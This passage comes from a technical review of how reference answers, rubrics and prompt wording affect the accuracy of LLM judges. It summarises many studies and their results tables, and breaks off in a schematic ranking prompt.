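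An early experiment with mathematics suggests that a reference can also help a judge use knowledge it already has. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten math questions, each pair in both orders, and counted the trials in which it accepted a wrong answer. With the ordinary prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written earlier without seeing the candidates. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the mistaken working in the candidates misled it, and it often repeated the same mistake. Because the experiment used only ten questions and a 2023 judge, its results are more of historical interest than a usable estimate.

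Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, measured how much small judges overrate wrong answers when they have no reference. They took 1,500 questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks covering common misconceptions, academic subjects and school science. For each question, four judges (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) rated the correct option and a wrong option from 1 to 5, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without it.

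| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Mean rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap between the two | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

Without the correct answer, the judges rated wrong answers too high and right answers too low, so the average ratings were closer to the middle of the scale. With the correct answer, the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers more than doubled.

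That overstates the effect a reference would have in practice. The correct answer under review was identical to the reference, so a judge could award it a 5 just by noticing the match, and more than half of the extra gap comes from those ratings. The drop for wrong answers, from 2.32 to 1.60, is better evidence, but it may not be due to the reference alone because Guerra and colleagues changed the rubric along with the prompt. The judges rated truthfulness when they had no reference and consistency with the reference when they had one.

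### Telling the judge what to do with the reference

Shi and colleagues worked with human choices between two answers, which is closer to the problem of ranking. Their 1,385 items come from five datasets:

- LLMBar-Natural (100 items), where one answer follows the instruction objectively better than the other;
- LLMBar-Adversarial (319), where the worse answer has some superficial attraction, such as better formatting or a more engaging tone;
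- MT-Bench (200), with expert votes and no ties;
- InstruSum (411), which has summaries written to specific instructions, and only cases on which all annotators agreed;
- HREF (355), which covers classification, extraction, rewriting, text generation and questions about a supplied text.

The selection leans toward cases with a clear winner. Shi and colleagues left out HREF's brainstorming and open questions, partly because they are more subjective. A single reference is most likely to mislead on those tasks.

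GPT-4o wrote the reference answers. The eleven judges, all less capable than GPT-4o, have between 7 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average over the two. Random guessing would give about 50%.

| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Base, a basic prompt from earlier work | No | 72.3% |
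| Ref-Free, Shi and colleagues' own prompt | No | 73.7% |
| LLMBar-Ref, with little guidance on using the reference | Yes | 74.0% |
| HREF-Ref, also from earlier work | Yes | 74.8% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% |
| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% |

Shi and colleagues propose two prompts, RefEval and RefMatch. RefEval presents the reference as correct and effective. It instructs the judge to check each answer's facts against the reference, work out what makes the reference successful, see how closely each answer matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it. RefMatch only instructs the judge to pick the answer closer to the reference in meaning and style.

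The paper's headline improvement of 6.8 points is RefEval's lead over the basic prompt. But RefEval also contains general advice about factual errors and wordiness. Ref-Free contains the same advice without a reference, and RefEval's lead over it is 5.4 points. Some of that gain may still come from the prompt's wording rather than the reference. For instance, the warning against extra material could help on the adversarial items, where the worse answer is often showier.

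How the judge was told to use the reference mattered more than whether it had one. LLMBar-Ref beats LLMBar-Base by only 1.7 points, and HREF-Ref beats its reference-free version by 2.3. When Shi and colleagues gave RefEval a longer, more structured list of rules, accuracy fell to 75.2% with the same references and judges. If adding a reference to an existing prompt brings little improvement, the problem may therefore be the instructions rather than the reference.

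RefEval beat Ref-Free by 7.3 points on HREF, 7.1 on LLMBar-Adversarial, 5.8 on MT-Bench, 3.5 on InstruSum and 3.4 on LLMBar-Natural. The gain on MT-Bench, the closest of the five to ordinary conversation, is inflated because Ref-Free scored unusually low there, at 70.9%. The best prompt without a reference, the reference-free HREF prompt, reached 76.5% on MT-Bench. RefEval, which combines a good reference with careful instructions, scored 0.2 points higher, at 76.7%.

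### Weak judges gain most

The average conceals large differences between judges. Here they are in order of their accuracy without a reference:

| Judge | Ref-Free | RefEval | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 77.5% | +5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.5% | 77.4% | +2.9 |
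| GLM-4-9B | 77.3% | 79.5% | +2.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.1% | 84.9% | +4.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |

The changes average 4.2 points, not 5.4. The paper's figures by judge and by dataset don't match, so the average improvement can only be given as about four or five points. The paper also describes the improvement as statistically significant for every judge, but by its own figures Qwen-2.5-14B got worse and the change for Llama-3.1-70B was too small to distinguish from chance.

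With one reference answer, judges that started below 73% agreement with human rankings gained at least five points, while the three that started above 83% gained almost nothing. The two Gemma models don't fit this pattern, since they started above 80% and still gained almost five points. With a reference, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma did as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which matters to anyone paying for thousands of judgments.

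The judges' own knowledge is the most likely explanation for most of this. A reference answer adds little when the judge could have written a good one itself. GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.6% with references it had written itself and 86.8% under Ref-Free. It fell to 84.6% under RefMatch, although the same prompt had helped the eleven weaker judges by four points on average. Similarity to a good answer seems to be a better guide than a weak judge's own opinion, but not as good as a strong judge's.

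A strong judge might still gain from a reference better than any it could write itself. To test this, Shi and colleagues had an expert co-author correct some of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial. The expert saw the instruction but not the candidate answers or the human verdict.

| Judge | Ref-Free | RefEval, GPT-4o's references | RefEval, some references corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
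| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

All four judges improved, but the expert corrected only 23 of the 319 references, all for items that GPT-4o had judged wrongly. GPT-4o's score on those items could hardly fall, and its overall gain of 1.6 points amounts to about five items. The result makes it plausible that carefully checked references help strong judges, but a fair test would correct a random sample of references, including some for items the judge had got right.

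The pattern is similar in pointwise judging, where the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 and the higher-scored answer counts as its choice. Average agreement rose from 67.8% to 73.6% for the eleven open judges and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This comparison is with the basic prompt, so part of the gain probably comes from the better instructions.

Shi and colleagues then used reference-guided judging to train two small models, each of which judged its own answers. Llama-3-8B scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval after judging with references from DeepSeek-V3, compared with 67.5 after judging without them. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval, so these scores aren't direct evidence about human preferences. Both models improved substantially on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, the Qwen model improved less, but Llama still improved considerably.

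### Other writers and more references

GPT-4o isn't the only suitable writer. Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with single references from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the average accuracy of the eleven judges was above the reference-free level every time. (Much weaker writers are a different matter, which the next section takes up.)

A judge with several references can decide the same pair once with each and take a majority vote. Average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 81.8% with two, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Using five references therefore requires five times as many judgments as using one and raises accuracy by less than one point, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first three. The 81.4% with one reference is higher than the 79.1% for GPT-4o's references, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

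Putting the references into a single prompt worked less well than using one reference or voting. On the four datasets other than HREF, RefEval's accuracy was 78.2% with one reference and 78.9% with voting. With three references in the same prompt, accuracy was 76.2% when the judge had to consider the candidates' overall similarity to them, and 74.8% when it had to look for the best match to any one of them. All of these references were meant to be good, so the result doesn't show what happens with a list that runs from good to bad.

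References also made the judges agree more with each other. Two judges chose the same answer 76.6% of the time on average under Ref-Free and 81.4% under RefEval. But agreement between judges didn't always rise in step with agreement with people. On LLMBar-Adversarial, accuracy rose by 7.1 points and agreement between judges by only 2.0. On MT-Bench, agreement between judges rose by 7.1 points, yet RefEval was barely more accurate than the best reference-free prompt. A shared reference can lead judges to the same verdict even when people would choose differently.

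### A reference or a rubric?

Writing a good reference for every question takes work, and so does writing a rubric. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the two on BiGGen-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks with human scores from 1 to 5. They started from a prompt containing both a reference and a rubric, and removed one or both. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored each answer five times, and these are the correlations between the average of the five scores and the human score:

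| The prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Rubric only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Both | 0.666 | 0.641 |

The rubric raised agreement more than the reference did for both judges, and each had a larger effect on the weaker judge. Their benefits also overlap. For GPT-4o, the reference added 0.104 without a rubric but only 0.028 with one. This makes sense for BiGGen-Bench, because it has a separate rubric for each task, and a rubric that specific can reveal part of the answer. A reference would probably help more alongside a general rubric about clarity and accuracy.

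Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. Judges apparently need descriptions of both ends of the scale and can infer the middle scores, but a gold reference shows only the top end.

For GPT-4o, averaging five scores without a reference worked about as well as taking one score with a reference. A single score, with the randomness in the model's output switched off, had a correlation of 0.635 when the prompt contained both the rubric and the reference. The average of five scores with the rubric alone had a correlation of 0.638. The reference also didn't make the five scores more alike. Their consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.908 with the reference and 0.921 without it.

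Chen and colleagues made the same comparison with newer judges and much longer texts, averaging over 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They tested seven models, one of them both with and without its extended reasoning mode, which makes eight judges. Averaging their accuracies for each test gives this picture:

| Test | Neither | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer of a long solution correct? | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
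| Research reports, existing dataset | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Research reports, new dataset | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Medical reviews, insight | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Average | 52.6% | 55.4% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

The reference gives the larger average gain, at 6.0 points. But about three quarters of that gain comes from the first row, where the judge mostly has to compare a final answer with the correct one. Over the other five tests, the reference adds only 1.9 points on average. It lowers accuracy on the content of scientific surveys and on medical insight, where two good texts can say different things. The rubric, by contrast, doesn't help with checking a final answer but helps a great deal with research reports, whose quality has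 several dimensions that a judge could otherwise overlook.

Giving judges both a reference answer and a rubric didn't combine their full benefits. Part of the reason may be that overlong prompts count as errors here, and adding both to a long candidate answer makes such prompts more likely. The comparison leaves out creative writing because no suitable reference answers were available for it.

The same experiment shows whether newer judges still benefit. Here are the averages over the six tests for four of them, with the change on the five tests other than checking a final answer:

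| Judge | Neither | Reference | Change without the final-answer test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 47.9% | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 66.5% | +2.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.2% | 65.0% | +0.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4% | 61.2% | −3.2 |

With a reference answer, all four judges became much better at checking final answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 59.8% to 89.2%, and GPT-5.2, the best of the eight without help, rose from 70.9% to 82.3%. Elsewhere, a reference made little difference to three of them and made Kimi-K2.6 worse. GPT-5.2 did better there with a rubric, at 52.5%. These judges date from mid-2026 or earlier, so the figures don't cover the strongest models now available.

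### How far a checked reference gets a judge

Even with an excellent reference, the judge still has to compare it with the candidates. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges do this in *LFQA-E*, using 7,323 pairs of paragraph-length answers to 1,618 questions. The English questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the Chinese ones from practice and entrance exams. Two experts checked that every reference contained the information needed to answer the question. The two candidates in each pair were close in quality, and the judge could declare a tie.

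People choosing between the same answers, with the same references, matched the established labels 79.9% of the time. The best of the judges in this selection was GPT-5:

| Judge | Average accuracy over the two languages |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| ROUGE-1 | 52.6% |

Every judge had the reference, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the reference helped. But it shows that missing knowledge can't fully explain the judges' errors. The annotators picked out the key points of the reference and looked for them in each answer. Fan and colleagues found that o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 most often erred by missing those key points or by not penalizing irrelevant and incorrect material.

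Ties explain some of the shortfall. GPT-4o recognized only 9.2% of the pairs that humans rated as ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese. With those pairs removed, its accuracy rose to 63.9%, still well below the human figure with ties included. Sharing a reference also didn't make the judges agree with each other. On the English questions, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B were each right more than 60% of the time, but they mostly made different mistakes, and the kappa between them was only 0.06.

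## What happens when the reference is weak, wrong or too narrow?

Two experts checked every reference in *LFQA-E*, but most references get less care. A model often writes them, some contain mistakes, and many give only one of several good answers.

A wrong reference usually makes a judge less accurate than no reference. A reference the judge wrote itself adds little on the questions where the judge most needs help. Even a correct reference can lead the judge to give a lower score to a different but equally good answer.

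### References that the judge writes itself

The easiest reference to get is one that the judge writes before it grades the candidates. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested such references in *No Free Labels*. People labeled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. The questions came from MT-Bench and BFF-Bench, a new set of hard questions on business and finance. The judges graded the responses with no reference, with their own unchecked answer to the question, or with a correct human-written answer.

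The judges agreed well with people on questions they could answer correctly themselves and poorly on questions they couldn't, a gap hidden in the overall agreement figures. Giving the judges their own answers as references did little to close this gap, while human-written references closed most of it. With human-written references, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a weaker judge, agreed with people more than GPT-4o did with model-written references, which could be wrong.

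Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a simple model that helps to explain this. They assume that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and accepts a candidate only if the two match. Let *c* be the probability that the judge's own answer is right. Let *ρ* be the probability that, when a candidate is wrong, the judge has made the same mistake. The judge then accepts a right candidate with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability *ρ*. The chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is

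½ × (1 + *c* − *ρ*)

A judge that guesses scores 0.5. A judge that can answer 60% of the questions scores 0.80 if it never shares a candidate's mistake, but 0.60 if it shares the mistake in 40% of the cases where the candidate is wrong.

The model describes judges without a reference, but it extends easily to judges that write their own. Writing a reference makes the comparison explicit but gives the judge no new information. A judge that swaps Wi-Fi and Bluetooth will make the same error in its reference, and the swapped answer from the first section will match that reference perfectly. A correct reference from a person raises *c* to 1 and lowers *ρ* to 0, so only the judge's skill at comparing texts still matters.

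Self-written references do help when the judge has the knowledge but fails to use it, as GPT-4 did in Zheng and colleagues' math experiment.

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested their model on three tasks in which each question has one correct answer. The judge was Claude Sonnet, without a reference:

| Task | Sonnet's own accuracy | Chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | 26.7% | 0.489 |
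| Factual questions, free text | 56.7% | 0.735 |
| Graduate-level science, four options | 62.6% | 0.735 |

In mathematics, Sonnet was barely better than guessing at solving the problems and no better than guessing at grading the answers. The first two grading figures compare only answers to the same question. The third pools answers to different questions, which tends to inflate it. On the factual questions, pooling raised the figure from 0.735 to 0.855.

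One result exceeded the model's upper limit, with Claude Haiku reaching 0.794 on the science questions when its own accuracy implied at most 0.694. Pooling may account for this, or the candidate's working may have helped Haiku find the answer. Some answers are also easier to check than to produce, for instance when the units are wrong, so a judge's own accuracy only roughly limits how well it can grade.

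### A weak judge with the answer, a strong judge without it

A much newer judge shows the same dependence on the reference. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Six systems, all using Qwen3-14B to write their answers, produced 4,530 answers between them. A program calculated the correct answers from 45,441 device records, so the figures below are for agreement with a computed truth, not with people. They are Cohen's kappas:

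| Judge | Question and answer only | With retrieved passages | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 |

Both small judges did better with the correct answer than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. These questions are an extreme case because many ask for a median or a trend across a large number of devices, which no model is likely to have memorized and which eight retrieved passages can't settle. On comparisons between materials and on trends over time, Opus had a kappa of at most 0.09 without the correct answer and at least 0.90 with it.

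The ranking of the six systems got worse too. One system answered from stored knowledge alone and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B, judging without references, ranked it first and accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers. Qwen3-14B had also written those answers, but shared mistakes can't be the only explanation, because Qwen3-8B accepted even more of them (91.3%). Small judges may accept a confident number because they have no way to check it.

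A model can write the reference if it knows the correct answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 decision models, which resemble LLM judges but return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference for each question. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which correctness decides which answer is better, the references raised the accuracy of the weakest of the 14 from 66.6% to 88.0%. Eleven of the models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% with references, while GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% when it judged the pairs itself with reasoning. The references gave the models most of the benefit of GPT-5.6's knowledge, and the models' accuracy leveled off close to GPT-5.6's own.

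By the same reasoning, references from a weak writer can lower a judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge grades 85% of answers correctly on its own and then receives references that are right 70% of the time. If it follows them faithfully, its accuracy will fall toward 70%. Whether a weak reference does harm therefore depends on how much the judge relies on it over its stored knowledge.

### Does the judge follow a false reference?

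*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests this by replacing correct references with false ones, some random and some plausible. Candidate answers match either the original or the false reference, and the right verdict depends only on the reference in the prompt. For example, if the question is when Bluetooth first appeared and the reference has been changed from 1998 to 2006, the judge should mark "2006" as correct and "1998" as incorrect.

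The measure is the judge's accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the swapped ones. A judge that ignores the reference and relies on what it knows will have a large gap. A judge that always follows the reference will have none. The study covers 13 judges, and these are results for three of them with random swaps on SciQ, a set of science exam questions:

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Gap in points |
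|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning first | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 |

GPT-4o gave the required verdict in only about half the cases with a false reference. It must have been able to compare two short answers, since it made almost no mistakes with the original references.

GPT-5 had almost no gap left, so the paper's conclusion that capability doesn't fix the problem is too strong for these figures. GPT-4o's results do show that a judge can be very accurate with ordinary references and still depart from false ones, so capability doesn't guarantee that a judge will follow the reference. But we can't tell from the comparison whether GPT-5 improved because it is more capable, because it reasons before answering, or because OpenAI trained it to follow instructions more closely. The comparison also covers only random swaps on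 one dataset, and plausible false references might affect GPT-5 differently.

Changing the prompt mostly failed to fix GPT-4o. Few-shot examples hardly changed the gap on SciQ, which was 48.7 in one condition and 49.2 in the other. This is unsurprising if the examples only show ordinary grading, where the reference agrees with what the judge knows. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step helped with plausible swaps but often hurt with random ones, possibly because reasoning about an absurd reference gives the judge more opportunity to recall the true answer and prefer it.

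In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment but defined a mistake in the opposite way. They took 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks, each with one answer by GPT-3.5. Three people marked every answer, and the majority mark became the standard. Five LLM judges then marked the same answers with no solution, with the official solution, and with a false solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the official ones, for example by multiplying a number by ten or reversing its sign.

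The table gives each judge's average error as a share of the available marks. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the proportion of false solutions at which the judge would do equally well with no solutions at all:

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution | Break-even share of false solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 30% |
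| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 4% |

Every judge did worse with a false solution than with none. Grok 4.1 gains so little from correct solutions that the benefit would disappear if one solution in 25 were false, whereas for Claude Opus 4.5 it would take almost one in three. These figures assume that false solutions are spread evenly over the questions and resemble the ones in the experiment. Real mistakes probably cluster on hard questions, where the judge is also least able to notice them.

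The judges' ordering of the answers only partly survived false solutions, though Yeadon and colleagues describe it as intact. Claude Opus 4.5's Spearman correlation with the human marks was 0.820 with no solution, 0.885 with the correct one and 0.719 with the false one. Each question had only one answer, so these correlations compare answers to different questions. A false reference should do more damage when ranking several answers to one question, because the answers that lose marks are the correct ones. On five questions, all five judges gave zero to an answer that had received full human marks.

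In both studies, the judges relied partly on the reference and partly on their own knowledge, although one study faults judges for ignoring false references and the other for following them. GPT-4o followed the false references about half the time. When the physics judges were given a false solution and an answer that deserved full marks, their scores were off by an average of 29% to 60% of the marks. A user would have had trouble predicting whether the reference or the judge's own knowledge would decide a given verdict.

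### Should a judge obey a reference that it has reason to doubt?

*Judging Against the Reference* assumes that the judge should follow the reference, and several published prompts share this assumption. The prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) forbids the judge to check the answer for itself and makes the reference the only standard of correctness. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, the judge must treat the reference as true even when the judge disagrees with it. By default the judge doesn't see the images, so it can't work out the answer for itself.

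The argument for making a judge follow the reference is that the judge's doubts about it are often mistaken. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) describe a question about the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles. The reference and the candidate both named Hermann Müller, but Mistral 7B marked the candidate wrong and gave Gustav Stresemann as the answer. A judge's stored knowledge also goes out of date. Another question asked for the date of the most recent game between two American football teams. The reference gave a date in November 2024 and the candidate gave one in January 2023, but the judge accepted the candidate and wrote that the two dates matched.

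The argument for letting a judge depart from its reference is that references are sometimes wrong, and a judge that always follows them then marks down the best answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example from software that checks contracts. A data-processing bug had labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. Well-known test sets also contain mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found answer keys that treat percentage growth as linear.

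Some evidence on who tends to be right comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. It flagged a question whenever at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the official one. An automated verifier then reached these conclusions on 998 flagged questions:

| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The official answer is right | 653 | 65.4% |
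| The official answer is wrong and the models are right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both are wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Even when half or more of the models agreed on a different answer, the official answer was right almost three times as often as the models were. These models were answering questions, not grading, but a judge that trusted its own answer over the reference would face the same odds. (The figures don't reveal how common wrong answers are in these benchmarks as a whole, because the audit examined only questions on which models disagreed with the key.)

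Following the reference is therefore the better default when somebody has checked it. But 238 wrong answers are too many to ignore, and the judge can help find them with little extra work. A sensible prompt would have the judge assess separately whether the candidate matches the reference and whether the reference itself looks wrong. The score would depend only on the match, and a person would review the references that the judge flagged. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, makes a similar separation after the fact. It sorts apparent failures into model, grader and benchmark errors, and counts only the model errors against the model.

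A deliberately impossible test case can show whether a judge is following the reference answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* found an impossible case by accident. In one of its 47 contract cases, the expected answer was that a full stop in the opening paragraph was a fatal violation. No honest analysis could pass that case, so a perfect score on the whole set would have been a sign that something was wrong.

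### Good answers that differ from the reference

A correct reference can also mislead a judge if the judge treats it as the only acceptable answer. In the physics experiment, the official solutions slightly increased the number of cases in which all five judges gave zero to an answer with full human marks, from 9 to 12. They also greatly reduced the opposite error, in which all five gave full marks to an answer that people had given zero, from 13 cases to 2.

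A change of three cases could easily be chance, but the wider results support the same conclusion. On the 652 answers that people gave full marks, the error of the five judges' average mark was 0.079 without the official solution and 0.084 with it. The solutions helped the judges catch wrong answers but didn't help them recognise right ones. The rejected answers included estimates in a reasonable range, explanations in unusual wording, and a result of 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. The basic prompt asked the judges to credit correct alternative methods, but they also had an instruction to be strict.

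Longer answers leave more room for such differences. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), an LLM sometimes gave a proof a lower grade because its approach differed from the instructor's. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on a solution's quality 86.7% of the time, while the graduate assistants and the LLM agreed 67.3% of the time. Differences in approach explain only part of that gap, because the LLM also treated small errors as serious and required students to spell out steps that the course allowed them to skip.

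Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *MORQA*, come closest to measuring the penalty directly. Doctors had written three good answers to each of a set of questions about wound care. Yim and colleagues took one of the three as the candidate and had GPT-4o score it from 0 to 1 against the other two. GPT-4o also scored answers that it had written itself, against all three. The human figure for the doctors' answers is the share that other experts found acceptable:

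| Language and writer | Score from GPT-4o as judge | Score from experts |
|---|---|---|
| English, doctors | 0.552 | 0.975 |
| English, GPT-4o | 0.615 | 0.863 |
| Chinese, doctors | 0.660 | 0.975 |
| Chinese, GPT-4o | 0.783 | 0.661 |

Experts accepted nearly all of one another's answers, but GPT-4o gave those answers little more than half the available marks in English. It also reversed the experts' ranking, scoring its own answers above the doctors' in both languages. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the references, because GPT-4o may also favor its own style, its answers had three references to match instead of two, and the experts' acceptance rate isn't quite the same measure as the judge's score. Still, a gap of 0.42 on answers that experts consider good is hard to explain without some penalty for differing from the references.

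Older judges made similar mistakes on short factual answers. Badshah and Sajjad examined samples of wrong verdicts and found that GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B often rejected valid answers because their wording or level of detail didn't match the reference.

The problem is worst when agreement with the reference isn't what makes an answer good. Subramanian's decision models judged each response by whether its final answer agreed with the reference. On RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses, this worked badly for requests with precise instructions, because a response can agree with the reference and still break an instruction about length or format. On these requests, the decision model Kev-4B was right 28% of the time with the reference and 50% with a checklist of requirements, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, 11 of the 14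 models did worse with the reference than with the checklist. But even an unsuitable reference could help a weak model. Kev-4B scored 68.5% with the reference and 57.3% when it simply chose among the four responses.

### Do more references reduce the penalty?

If one reference is too narrow, the natural remedy is to add others. Yim and colleagues tested this with up to three expert answers in the prompt. The figures are averages of the Kendall, Pearson and Spearman correlations with expert ratings:

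| Questions and judge | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wound care, GPT-4o | 0.242 | 0.316 | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| Wound care, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.193 | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.371 |
| Dermatology, GPT-4o | 0.184 | 0.422 | 0.390 | 0.380 |
| Dermatology, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.138 | 0.443 | 0.458 | 0.414 |

Each additional reference raised agreement for both judges on wound care. On dermatology, the first reference made a very large difference, but the others brought no reliable improvement. Yim and colleagues suggest that the dermatology references varied too much and sometimes contained several different answers to the same question. Each set has at most 300 candidate answers, so the smaller changes in the table may be noise, but the overall rise on wound care is substantial.

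Badshah and Sajjad report that several accepted answers confused their judges, especially on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Shi and colleagues got better results by voting over separate references than by putting several in one prompt. These findings don't settle the matter because neither study measured the penalty itself, which would require counting how often judges reject valid answers as the number of references grows.

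The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the number of references. When references contradict one another, no candidate can match them all, so an instruction to compare the candidate with "the references" leaves the standard unclear. Yim and colleagues wrote a Chinese prompt for Prometheus, a judge trained specifically for grading, that required a candidate to be factually consistent with at least one reference. That rule seems right for open questions, although a similar instruction did poorly in Shi and colleagues' tests.

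For short answers, a developer can extend the list of references as gaps appear, but an open question has no comparable list to complete. While building *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), its developers noticed that many models gave the same "wrong" answer to some questions. It was a valid synonym missing from the list of accepted answers. The developers could spot the pattern because the judge had to justify each verdict in writing.

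## How does a judge rank an answer within a list of good and bad references?

In *LINKAGE* (2024), the judge receives a list of references ordered from good to bad and places each candidate answer within it. A candidate can rank high without resembling the best reference, as long as it seems about as good, so the list doesn't have to contain every good answer.

In an early test with Mistral-7B as the judge, this method agreed with people slightly better than ordinary scoring with the same list in the prompt. In a later test with GPT-4, ranking all the candidates together worked better. One weakness of ranking within a list is that a short list has few places, so many candidates tie.

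### The candidate's place is its score

The method has four steps:

1. Collect several answers to the question and sort them from best to worst.
2. Show the judge the question, the sorted list and one candidate.
3. Have the judge say which place the candidate would take in the list.
4. Repeat this for every other candidate with the same list, then rank the candidates by place.

In symbols, the score of the *i*-th candidate is

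score(*c*ᵢ) = *f*(*P*, *q*, *c*ᵢ, *R*)

where *f* is the judge model, *P* the instruction, *q* the question, *c*ᵢ the candidate and *R* the sorted reference list. With *K* references there are *K* + 1 possible places. First place means better than every reference, and place *K* + 1 means worse than all of them. A low number is therefore good, and anyone correlating places with human grades has to reverse the scale first. With four references, subtracting the place from 6 gives scores from 5 (best) to 1 (worst).

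Here is a schematic prompt for the question from the first section, with invented references:

| Part | Wording in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Four reference answers to the question follow, sorted from best to worst. Where would the new answer rank? Reply with a number from 1 (better than all four) to 5 (worse than all four). |
| Question | What is wifi vs bluetooth? |
| Reference 1 | "Wi-Fi connects devices to a local network and the internet; Bluetooth links two nearby devices directly." |
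| Reference 2 | "Bluetooth has a shorter range than Wi-Fi." |
| Reference 3 | "Both are wireless, but Wi-Fi is better." |
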